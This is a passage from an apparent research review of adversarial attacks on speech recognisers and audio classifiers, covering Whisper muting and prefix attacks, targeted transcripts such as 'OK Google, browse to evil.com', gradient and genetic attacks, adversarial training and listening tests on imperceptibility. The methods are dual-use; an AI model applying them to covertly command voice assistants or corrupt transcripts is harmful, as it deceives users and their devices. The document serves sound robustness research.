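| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |
| SpeechBrain | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |

At 40 decibels, the perturbation has one ten-thousandth of the power of the white noise, yet it reduced the largest model's accuracy about as much. The most informative comparison is between Whisper small and SpeechBrain, which are similar in size and make about the same number of errors on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors than SpeechBrain in noise but practically the same number under attack, so its additional training data seem to have made it more robust to noise but not to attack.

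The largest Whisper model did much better under attack than the smallest. Its larger size may make it more robust, or 200 steps may be too few to find the worst perturbations for a large model.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The first token was especially hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. The attack succeeded on 9 to 17 of the 17 clips, depending on the model. The sample is tiny, and the results for the larger models are hard to interpret. They count an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 decibels, yet they report a mean SNR of 26.6 decibels for the successful attacks on the largest model.

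Another attack targeted only the language prediction that multilingual versions of Whisper make before they transcribe a recording. This prediction affects everything the decoder writes. A perturbation at 45 decibels raised the medium model's word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and much of the output was a nonsensical mixture of the real language and the one the attacker had chosen. An early mistake in the readout can therefore ruin a whole transcript.

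### Silencing Whisper without altering the speech

Most of these attacks require a new search for every recording, which is impossible if the attacker doesn't know what someone is about to say. A universal perturbation avoids this by reusing one δ for all recordings. According to *DUAP* (2026), Neekhara and colleagues introduced universal perturbations that raise a recogniser's error rate, and Zong and colleagues developed ones that force a particular transcript. *TransferBreaker* points out that such a perturbation works on many recordings but is less effective on each. Olivier and Raj made a universal version of their language attack from only 70 sentences, and it raised error rates by 20 to 40 percentage points at about 40 decibels.

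These perturbations still overlap the speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead put a short sound before the speech and left the speech itself unchanged. Whisper's decoder stops writing when it outputs a special end marker. They optimised a 0.64-second sound to make the decoder output this marker first, whatever speech followed, and limited the sound's amplitude to 0.02, where 1 is the maximum.

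"Muting Whisper" made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested it by adding it to the start of 2,939 LibriSpeech clips that hadn't been used to make it. Depending on the model, between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

For the medium model, the few clips that the attack failed to silence were longer, normally producing 43 words compared with 17 for the silenced clips. The attack still cut their transcripts to 25 words on average. Most of the errors were missing words. Insertions and substitutions together made up less than 6 of the 51 percentage points of error, so the words Whisper did write were mostly what the speaker had said.

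Raina and colleagues also measured saliency, which is how strongly a tiny change in each part of the recording would affect the probability of the first token. In clips that the attack silenced, the medium model's saliency was 3,371 for the added sound and 143 for the speech. In clips where the attack failed, it was 314 for the added sound and 803 for the speech. They interpret this as the model attending to the added sound when the attack succeeds. That is plausible for the first token, but saliency doesn't measure how much of the speech remains in the encoder. The encoder combines information from the whole recording, so the added sound could have changed the vectors for the speech even though the speech in the recording is intact.

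The medium model was also much harder to silence when it translated French, German, Russian or Korean speech into English. The same sound silenced only 10.5% to 50.7% of those clips. The language and the task changed together, so it is unclear which mattered, but the sound evidently doesn't stop the model from processing speech in general.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) extended the method to newer models and to chosen transcripts. A sound lasting about one second made Whisper large-v3 output exactly "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 83.9% of unseen LibriSpeech clips, and its faster version, large-v3-turbo, for 96%. The sound makes the decoder write the sentence and then the end marker, so the transcript leaves out the real speech. The paper reports such results only for models whose decoder writes one token after another. CTC models have no end marker for the attacker to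 trigger, and each frame's characters depend much less on what came before.

### The attacks of 2026

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that perturbs a recording's internal features, taken from the speech encoder WavLM, and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound. The attack limits the perturbation to 10% of the features' overall size. Over 50 steps, it reduces the probability that Whisper small assigns to the correct transcript, while a penalty discourages jittery features and unusual energy above 6,000 hertz.

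The new attack raised Whisper small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.4% on 999 LibriSpeech clips. Three older methods did more damage to the undefended model, including the muting attack, which reached 99.5%. But the new attack was more effective against four adversarially trained versions of Whisper small. It caused error rates of 67% to 71% on these models, compared with 30% to 39% for the strongest older method and about 6% for the muting attack. The vocoder accounted for little of the damage, since the error rate was only 6.6% without the attack loss.

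However, all these clips came from attacks on the undefended model. The low figures for the older methods are therefore not proof that the defended models can resist those methods, since an attacker with access to a defended model could optimise the perturbation for it. The experiment does establish that defences trained on small waveform changes don't extend to this kind of change.

The experimenters also ran a small test in which they played 100 utterances by three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for the original recordings and 78.23% for the attacked ones. They call the result preliminary, which is fair because they kept the volume fixed and pointed the phones at the loudspeaker. They also didn't play vocoded speech without the attack, so they can't completely rule out that the vocoder and playback together caused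 some of the errors.

#### Guessing the next words

When speech is live, the attacker has to produce the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes the first few seconds of speech, uses the Llama 3 8B language model to predict how the text continues, and gives the sound and the text to a network that generates a three-second perturbation at an SNR of 20 decibels. In the attack's best case, the word error rate of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2.05% to 35.63%, compared with 15.15% when the same generator had no text.

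It seems doubtful that the attack benefits from knowing which words come next and preparing a perturbation to fit them. When Xie and colleagues replaced the system's predicted text with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, the error rate was only 23.53%, lower than with the prediction. The predicted text therefore helps for some other reason, which they don't identify.

The best case also assumes that the perturbation starts immediately, although the system needs 0.6 seconds on average to generate it. With a half-second delay, the error rate was 16.26% with text and 19.57% without it. With a one-second delay, the text helped again, raising the error rate by about 4 points. The text therefore helps a live attack less, and less consistently, than in the best case.

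Xie and colleagues also report that their system beat projected gradient descent, which had access to the whole recording and reached 17.01%. A search with that access could in principle find any perturbation that the generator found, so this search was probably weak, and 17.01% is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

#### The newest recognisers

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested seven recent recognisers, three of them commercial services whose weights are secret. They built the perturbations on other models, with the aim of changing the encoders' internal vectors as much as possible, so the results depend on transfer between models. On LibriTTS, a set of clean English recordings, the word error rates in per cent were:

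| Recogniser | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4 | 2.6 | 27.4 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2 | 2.7 | 63.6 |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0 | 2.9 | 33.5 |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9 | 2.5 | 43.7 |
| iFlytek | 3.6 | 3.8 | 49.6 |
| Doubao | 3.5 | 3.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2 | 6.7 | 46.1 |

The SNR was about 16 decibels for the attack and 15 for the random noise, so the attack did far more damage with slightly less power. But relative to the speech, these perturbations have more than 200 times the power of Olivier and Raj's, which had an SNR of 40 decibels, so the table can't show whether the newest recognisers are more or less robust than Whisper. An attack that used a recogniser's own weights would probably need much less power, at least for the four whose weights are public.

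Audio-language models were no more robust when Zhang and colleagues asked them for transcripts. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on the same recordings rose from about 3% to 97%.

None of these experiments tested NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet or Mistral's Voxtral, which are all prominent recognisers. A search found no attack results for them elsewhere, though some may exist. Canary would be an interesting target because, like Whisper, it can both transcribe and translate speech, and an attacker can exploit this flexibility.

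### What a wrong transcript establishes

A successful attack proves that at least one perturbation within the stated limit produces a wrong output, but a failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. The Houdini paper took the difficulty of its attack as a sign that speech was hard to attack, but attacks with a better loss and a longer search soon showed that it was not.

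The limits in these experiments also describe the signal rather than what people hear, which is why Qin and colleagues and Schönherr and colleagues designed attacks around the limits of human hearing. An SNR hardly applies to a sound that comes before the speech. Raina and colleagues expect their added sound to resemble static, which a listener might easily notice even though the words that follow are unchanged.

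An attack that works on a digital file may not work on sound played in a room. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial clips stopped working when played through a loudspeaker.

Usually the wrong output doesn't reveal what the model registered either. In a couple of experiments, however, the output itself contains the answer.

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, set Whisper's medium model to transcribe French and added the same sound to the start of every recording, which was meant to make the model translate into English instead. With the strongest sound, about 98% of the output was English. The translations scored 17.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, compared with 17.4 when Whisper was set to translate. These outputs are completely wrong as transcripts of French, but the model could hardly have translated the sentences so well without registering what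 they said.

That sound lasted five seconds and had practically no limit on its loudness. With the muting attack's limits of 0.64 seconds and an amplitude of 0.02, about 43% of the output was English. Individual clips almost always came out entirely in English or not in English at all. Translations from German were clearly worse than Whisper's normal ones, with a BLEU score of 13.0 instead of 18.9, so some information may have been lost or the attack may have worked less cleanly.

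One attack by Liu and colleagues makes the recogniser write "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe the real speech. Across 13 models, the phrase appeared at the start of 97.6% of transcripts, and the words after it differed from the normal transcript by only 8.2% on average. This difference was about 20% for the two newest Whisper models.

In both experiments, the attackers optimised the sound to preserve the content and left the speech itself unchanged. The results therefore show that a recogniser can give a wrong output while still registering the words, but not that it usually registers them when an attack covers the speech and is optimised only to produce a wrong transcript.

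## Attack experiments on classifiers of sounds and spoken keywords

A keyword or sound-event classifier picks one label from a fixed list for the whole clip, so an attacker only has to raise one label's score above the others. This doesn't require the CTC loss or a plan for aligning letters with the audio, and changes to any part of the clip can help, including the silence after the word. An untargeted attack is easier still, because any wrong label will do. If the classifier instead scores each label independently, the attacker can also make it miss a siren without making it report another sound.

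A fixed list of labels also makes the results easier to analyse, because researchers can try every pair of labels and look up the probability that the model still gives the original label after an attack. That probability does not necessarily measure how much of the original sound the model still registers.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Olivier and Raj used on Whisper, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

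x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(f(x_t), y)))

Here α is the step size. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function returns it to the edge of the allowed range. Suppose a sample has the value 0.300, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.002. After five upward steps the sample reaches 0.310 and stays there unless the gradient changes sign. PGD often starts from a random point in the allowed range, and ten such steps are enough to cross the whole range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the target label and subtracts each step instead of adding it.

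### Changing a keyword without the gradient

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradient. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a keyword classifier using only the probabilities it returned. Their genetic algorithm starts with many copies of a clip and adds random noise to some samples of each. Copies with a higher probability for the target label are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each new copy mixes the samples of two parents and occasionally gets more noise. The search stops when the target label has the highest probability or after a set number of generations (500 in their test).

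Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that classified spoken words with about 90% accuracy. They took 50 one-second clips of each of ten words and tried to make the network hear each clip as each of the other nine words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. They used a method that works without gradients, partly because they thought gradients couldn't be computed efficiently through the classifier's spectrogram features. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech showed otherwise, so an attacker with access to the weights could probably succeed more than 87% of the time.

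The attack altered only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, which can change a sample by at most 255. For a clip with a typical sample magnitude of 1,000, that guarantees an SNR of only 12 decibels. The actual SNR was probably higher because the attack left many samples unchanged, but the paper doesn't report it.

Alzantot and colleagues also asked 23 people to label 1,500 successfully attacked clips, without telling them the original or target words. The listeners chose the original word 89% of the time, the target 0.6% of the time and something else 9.4% of the time. Nobody labelled the original clips, so unclear recordings may have caused some of these errors.

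Only 0.6% of the listeners' answers matched the target word, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong words. The perturbations therefore don't seem to have made people hear the target, although the model output it for all of these clips. The answers don't show whether people noticed the noise.

### The confidence left on the original label

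*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) tested five models that assign a recording one of 41 labels, such as "Cello" or "Telephone". Four use mel spectrograms and one uses the raw waveform. All five had accuracies between 81% and 90% on ordinary test clips.

They compared white noise and FGSM with two iterative attacks. DeepFool treats the model as linear near the current clip, computes the smallest change that would reach a decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack, first designed for images, searches for a small perturbation that makes another label score higher than the original. The table gives averages for untargeted attacks on 246 clips.

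| Attack | Success | SNR | Probability of new label | Probability of original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 21% | 20 dB | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| FGSM | 31% | 20 dB | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| DeepFool | nearly 100% | 50 dB | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.5% | 51 dB | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The last two SNRs are averages of the figures for the individual models. The paper's summary instead gives 42 and 46 decibels. The 42 is the figure for the waveform model, so it may be a copying error.

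FGSM did only slightly better than white noise, while the iterative attacks changed almost every label with about a thousandth of the power. FGSM's single step was probably too long for the original gradient to stay accurate. Subramanian and colleagues describe the attacked clips as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no listening test.

They also tested whether similar sounds are easier to confuse, using targeted attacks on six instruments. With one method, the perturbation that changed the label from cello to violin had a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 57 decibels, and the one that changed it from cello to snare drum had an SNR of 56. These are nearly equal, so the attack probably doesn't work by adding the audible character of the target. It could still add non-robust features, which needn't be audible. The other method's SNRs, 93 to 109 decibels, are hard to believe,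 because rounding the clip to 16-bit samples would erase most of such a perturbation.

The last column of the table shows why the probability left on the original label after an attack is weak evidence about whether a model still hears the sound. For the same models and clips, that probability averaged 0.25 after DeepFool and 0.02 after the Carlini–Wagner attack. The difference mostly reflects when each attack stops. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, when the two leading labels are nearly tied, while the Carlini–Wagner attack evidently went well past that point.

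Softmax also lowers a label's probability whenever another label's score rises. In the ten-keyword example, raising the score of "go" from 3.5 to 8.0 would cut the probability of "stop" from 60% to about 2%, even though the score of "stop" stayed the same. Even a high leftover probability shows only that the original label's score is still competitive, not how much of the sound's detail is left in the internal vectors. In a later study, Subramanian transformed attacked clips to try to recover the original label.

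### Spectrograms, wavelets and accuracy

Two of the five models had nearly the same architecture, but one took waveforms as input and the other took spectrograms. Fooling the waveform model required perturbations 10 to 14 decibels louder than fooling the spectrogram model did. This suggests that the type of input affects robustness, though a single pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, compared three inputs using the same network, ResNet-18:

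- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarise the spectrum of each frame in a few numbers, here between 13 and 40.
- A short-time Fourier transform (STFT) gives an ordinary spectrogram without the mel bands.
- A discrete wavelet transform (DWT) compares the sound with stretched and shifted copies of a short wave, so it can locate brief high-pitched sounds more precisely in time.

They trained models on three collections of everyday sounds, such as sirens and dog barks, and ran six attacks on each model. They report that robustness falls as accuracy rises, and repeat the claim in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022). The table uses their 2020 results to test this claim. For each input, it takes the most accurate setting and averages the fooling scores over the six attacks, where a score of 1 means that the attacks always work. Each cell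 lists results for the collections ESC-10, ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, in that order.

| Input | Accuracy | Mean fooling score |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 73%, 70%, 71% | 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 |
| STFT | 85%, 84%, 92% | 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 |
| DWT | 86%, 86%, 95% | 0.94, 0.93, 0.93 |

The wavelet models were the most accurate but had the lowest fooling scores, and the STFT models were 12 to 21 percentage points more accurate than the MFCC models but had practically the same scores. More accurate models were therefore not generally less robust. There may still be a trade-off in tuning a given input, because when only its settings changed, such as the sampling rate, the most accurate setting also had the highest mean fooling score. This held for all three inputs and all three collections.

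The scores are also a poor measure of robustness, because five of the six attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attack can fool almost any model, and all the averages are above 0.9. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also counted the gradient computations each attack needed, which measures the attacker's effort rather than how loud the perturbation has to be. Attacks on the wavelet models generally needed more.

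Another problem is that the attacks changed the spectrograms, not the sound. The 2022 paper argues that spectrograms and waveforms can be converted into each other, but that isn't true of spectrograms that discard the phase, and an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound. The paper's attacks on waveform models reduced performance by only about 30% on average. Subramanian and colleagues succeeded on at least 98% of clips with their waveform model, so the weaker result probably has more to do with the attacks than with waveforms. Wavelets look promising, but these experiments don't establish their advantage for attacked audio at a fixed loudness.

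The two groups also got very different results when they tried their attacks on models the attacks weren't built for. At most 10% of Subramanian and colleagues' attacks transferred, compared with 48% to 77% of Esmaeilpour and colleagues'. The smaller perturbations barely crossed the original model's decision boundary, so it isn't surprising that they rarely crossed another model's.

### Training against an attacker

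Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training objective:

min_θ E[max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with no number in δ larger than ε

The inner problem is to find the perturbation that an attacker could use to raise the loss most for the current weights θ. The developer's outer problem is to find weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the software attacks a batch of clips, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked clips, and repeats this with the next batch, computing new attacks because the weights have changed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers use FGSM or PGD to approximate the worst case, and a model trained on weak attacks may still fail against stronger ones.

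Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, trained six networks on FGSM attacks, using two of the same sound collections. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell by about 7 to 29 percentage points. When the size of the perturbation was limited, the average fooling score was 49% to 59%. Without the limit, the score was again above 90%, but the attacks needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as for ordinary models (about 3 to 9 decibels more). The training made the networks more robust, but the gain was modest for such a large loss of accuracy.

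### Recognising birds in new places

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can also make a model more accurate. They trained models on recordings that usually have one clearly audible bird and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in seven places, where several species often call at once over background noise. The models label each five-second clip with every species they detect.

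One model was ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network. The other, AudioProtoPNet, uses the same encoder but compares parts of each recording with 20 learned prototypes for each species. Their training loss, in simplified form, was

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary clips, and the second penalises changes in the output under attack. Sallo and colleagues' formula includes only the loss on attacked clips, which may partly explain why their models lost so much accuracy. Heinrich and colleagues also perturbed the model's weights during training to make it less sensitive to small changes in them.

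They trained one version of each model on output attacks, which raise the loss on the labels, and another on embedding attacks, which change the encoder's vectors as much as possible without using the labels. Attackers can use the second approach on the encoder of an audio-language model too. Here the embedding attack maximises the average of

1 − max(0, cos(z, z'))

over 152 positions in the encoder's output, where z and z' are the vectors at one position before and after the attack. The value is 0 if a vector keeps its direction and 1 if it turns by a right angle or more.

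#### Accuracy without an attack

The main metric was mean average precision, which measures how consistently the model ranks clips containing each bird species above clips without it, with 1 as a perfect score. After ordinary training, both models averaged 0.38 over the seven places. Training on output attacks raised this to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, while training on embedding attacks gave 0.39 and 0.41. The largest gain was in the Amazon basin, where AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32. In Hawaii, ConvNeXt got slightly worse.

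The gains tended to be larger in places whose recordings differed more from the training data. The rank correlation was 0.75 for embedding attacks and 0.43 for output attacks, but with only seven places, neither is strong evidence. Heinrich and colleagues also trained each model five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference of 0.01 is more than variation between training runs.

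It isn't clear that the attacked clips caused the improvement. On an eighth set of recordings, used to choose ε, training on output attacks raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to 0.56 with an ε of 0.1. But an ε of 0.001, which hardly changes the spectrogram, raised it to 0.53. Ordinary training used neither the attacks nor the weight perturbations, so the weight perturbations may account for much of the gain. Training with the weight perturbations alone would show whether they do.

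#### Performance under attack

To test robustness, Heinrich and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD and calculated

score = exp(1 − P_clean / P_attacked), or 1 if this is larger than 1

P is the mean average precision. A score of 0.89 means that the model kept about 90% of its normal performance, and 0.15 means that it kept about a third. Even a score below 0.01 can leave up to 18%, so a zero in the table doesn't mean that the model failed completely. These are the results for AudioProtoPNet, with ε in standard deviations of the spectrogram's values:

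| Training | Embedding attack, ε = 0.01 | Embedding attack, ε = 0.05 | Output attack, ε = 0.001 | Output attack, ε = 0.01 | Output attack, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| On embedding attacks | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| On output attacks | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Training on output attacks gave better protection against both output and embedding attacks than training on embedding attacks did. But no version withstood an output attack with an ε of 0.05, half the size of the perturbations used in training. One likely reason is that training used a single FGSM step, while the test used ten. Attacks with more steps or more random starts might lower the other scores too.

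Another attack was designed to make part of a recording match a randomly chosen prototype. With an ε of 0.1, it reduced the ordinary AudioProtoPNet to roughly 37% of its normal performance but closed only about a quarter of the distance to the prototype. After training on output attacks, the model kept about 60% of its normal performance, and the attack closed only about 6% of the distance. The attack therefore moved the ordinary model's vectors far enough to badly degrade its labels, but the vectors still did not closely resemble the target prototype.

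All of these keyword, sound-event and bird classifiers are convolutional networks, some with recurrent layers. The experiments didn't include audio transformers or models such as CLAP, which compares a sound with written descriptions. They also attacked each clip separately and didn't test universal perturbations, which are designed to work on many clips. Their success rates may not apply to those models or to universal perturbations.

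#### What happened to the vectors

Heinrich and colleagues also plotted the encoder's vectors for five bird species in two dimensions, using the ordinarily trained models and an ε of 0.05. Before the attacks, the clips formed overlapping groups by species. Embedding attacks destroyed these groups. Output attacks left some groups visible, although they reduced the models' performance at least as much.

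This fits the geometric argument that an attack can change the output while information about the original sound survives. It is only weak evidence, though, because a two-dimensional plot can distort the distances between vectors, and the paper doesn't measure how well the species could still be told apart. The output attack also uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so clips of the same species may get similar perturbations. This could keep them grouped even if the vectors no longer contained information about the bird's sound. A probe trained only on unattacked recordings would be a better test, because it couldn't have learned to recognise the perturbations.

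## What people hear in attacked audio

Alzantot and colleagues' listeners still recognised most of the attacked keywords, but nobody asked them whether the clips sounded strange. *SirenAttack* (2019), which describes another attack on a keyword classifier, asked online listeners about both the words and the noise. Each person heard 20 ordinary clips and 20 attacked ones. They recognised 93.5% of the ordinary words and 92% of the attacked ones, and nobody heard the word that the classifier output. Yet 38.5% of the participants called the attacked clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% called them noisy. The paper describes the attack as stealthy, which seems too strong when about half the listeners heard noise.

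### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

A limit on the peak or power of a perturbation treats every frequency alike, but human hearing doesn't. A loud sound makes people less sensitive to quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called auditory masking. For example, a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 hertz raises the level at which people can hear other sounds near 1,000 hertz. At frequencies far from the tone, that level stays at the threshold in quiet, the faintest level a person can hear in silence. MP3 encoders use masking to select which details of a recording to discard, and an attacker can use it to choose where to add sound.

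Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from the MP3 model. The thresholds limit how much energy the attack may add to each frequency band in each short stretch of a recording, though some settings let the perturbation exceed them by a fixed margin. The attack also searches for the timing at which the target phrase best fits the original speech. It made Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, output the target phrase in up to 98% of cases, and took less than two minutes for a ten-second recording.

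In the first of their listening tests, people transcribed attacked clips. None of them could make out the hidden phrase, and they understood the original speech as accurately as before the attack. In the second, listeners rated the sound quality of several versions of a recording, with the unaltered original hidden among them. Masking greatly improved the ratings, but Vadillo and Santana (2020) point out in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* that the attacked clips still scored considerably lower than the originals.

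Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built masking into the attack's loss. Their software calculates the threshold in three steps:

1. It divides the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (about an eighth of a second) and computes the energy at each frequency.
2. It looks for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that are above the threshold in quiet and stronger than anything else close by in frequency.
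3. It gives each masker a curve that falls away on both sides, then combines these curves with the threshold in quiet.

The result is a threshold θ(k) for each frequency k in each window. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation at that frequency, the masking loss is

average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Suppose a window has only three frequencies, with thresholds of 50, 40 and 20 decibels. A perturbation at 45, 43 and 12 decibels exceeds only the middle threshold, by 3 decibels, so the loss averaged over the three frequencies is 1. A perturbation at 49, 39 and 19 decibels has more total power, but its loss is zero because it stays below every threshold.

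The attack first finds a perturbation with a small peak that makes the recogniser output the target sentence. It then removes the limit on the peak and minimises the recognition loss plus α times the masking loss. It raises α while the perturbation still works and lowers α when it fails. Against Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, the attack produced the target sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

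### Inaudible alone, sometimes audible side by side

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to wear headphones. Each person made 20 comparisons in one of three tests. The researchers removed three people who got obvious check questions wrong. For comparison, the researchers used Carlini and Wagner's attack to produce the same target phrases.

| Question | No attack | Carlini–Wagner attack | Masked attack |
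|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? ("yes") | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the original) | 50% expected by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? ("yes") | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When people heard one clip at a time, they reported noise in masked clips about as often as in unaltered ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But when they could compare a masked clip with its original, they chose the original 66% of the time. If they heard a difference in some pairs and guessed in the rest, they heard it in about a third of the pairs (0.32 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.66). Qin and colleagues call their clips effectively imperceptible. That fairly describes what a victim would experience, since victims rarely have the original, but people can sometimes hear the difference when they compare the two directly.

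A version of the attack designed to survive echoes in simulated rooms did much worse on the same three tests. It needs a louder perturbation, and listeners reported noise in 83% of answers even with masking, and in 100% without it. The attack also produced the target sentence only about half the time.

In this second round, people reported noise in 6% of the unaltered recordings, down from 19%. Qin and colleagues suggest that unaltered clips seem cleaner when people hear them alongside obviously noisy ones. A percentage from a listening test therefore partly depends on the other clips in the test, and it means little without a figure for unaltered clips from the same test. When listeners judge whether two clips differ, pairs of identical clips provide this baseline. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), for example, describes a test in which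 35 listeners judged 30 pairs, nine of them identical.

Whether people hear a perturbation also depends on their hearing and equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of imperceptibility needs a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones, because researchers can't control listeners' hearing or equipment online. Poor headphones in a noisy room would probably hide a perturbation, so online tests are more likely to underestimate audibility than to overestimate it. Small details of the set-up can instead make a perturbation easier to notice. For *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers judged clips in an online player that also displayed each waveform, which might have revealed sound added to a silent passage.

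### Perturbations that pass on paper

Vadillo and Santana tested whether the usual measurements predict what people notice. They attacked a keyword classifier with universal perturbations, each designed to work on any recording of a particular word. In preliminary trials, they had found perturbations fitted to a single clip undoubtedly imperceptible, but universal ones have to be louder.

Earlier work on speech recognisers had generally accepted perturbations whose peak was at least 32 decibels below the peak of the speech. The new perturbations met this standard in about 90% or more of the clips for every class except silence.

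Eighteen people then listened to the clips. Each named the command in 12 of them and rated how natural they sounded, from 1 (a clearly artificial disturbance) to 5 (no artificial disturbance). Each person also did six ABX trials. In each trial, they heard an original clip and its attacked version, labeled A and B in either order, then heard one of the two again as X and had to say whether X was A or B.

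The words remained perfectly recognisable. Listeners misidentified 9 of 110 original clips and 4 of 106 attacked ones. But 65.5% of the original clips received a naturalness score of 4 or 5, compared with only 33% of the attacked ones. In the ABX trials, the results depended on how loud the original recording was:

| Original recording | Correct ABX answers |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
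| Loud | 55.6% |

For loud recordings, the listeners did about as well as chance, but with only 36 trials at each level, the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 72%. The journal version, by Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), used 36 listeners and also concluded that the conventional metrics do not reliably measure what people perceive.

The rule that anything below −32 decibels is acceptable clearly failed with the 18 listeners, but the decibel figure may still rank clips roughly by how noticeable their perturbations are. The perturbations were all of roughly similar size, so they were quietest relative to the speech in the loud recordings, which is also where people failed to notice them.

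A single signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for a whole clip combines the word with the near-silence around it. Suppose a word lasts 0.4 seconds at a typical amplitude of 1,000, and the other 0.6 seconds contain only background noise at a typical amplitude of 10. A perturbation with a typical amplitude of 10 throughout gives an SNR of 36 decibels for the whole clip. The perturbation is 40 decibels quieter than the speech during the word, but as loud as the background noise before and after it.

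Vadillo and Santana therefore measured the perturbation separately within the word and in the background. Within the word, almost all their perturbations were well below −32 decibels. In the background, most were above −32 when they compared average rather than peak levels, and about half were above −20. Their page of sound examples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a clip with a perturbation level of −32 decibels by the usual measure and −7 by the one they propose.

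### What the measurements leave out

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) doesn't measure when or at which frequencies the perturbation occurs. A perturbation of the same power can be inaudible during a vowel but obvious in the pause after it, or inaudible close to a strong tone but obvious two octaves above it.

A masking threshold accounts for frequency, but calculating it requires assuming a playback volume. Qin and colleagues set the strongest component of a recording to 96 decibels, and Schönherr and colleagues to 95. A listener who turns the volume up may hear sounds calculated to be below the threshold in quiet. The threshold also describes a typical ear, and people's hearing varies.

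Timing is another weakness, because a window of an eighth of a second can contain both silence and the beginning of a word. The word's energy raises the threshold for the whole window, so the attack may add sound to the silence too. But a loud sound hides what comes before it only very briefly, which may be one reason Qin and colleagues' listeners could sometimes tell the clips apart.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a standard algorithm that compares a degraded recording with the original and estimates the quality rating people would give it, on a scale from roughly 1 to 4.5. Engineers designed it for telephone networks and speech compression, not for optimised perturbations. It measures quality rather than audibility, so a faint click that everyone hears may hardly affect the rating. It also doesn't check whether the words are still the same.

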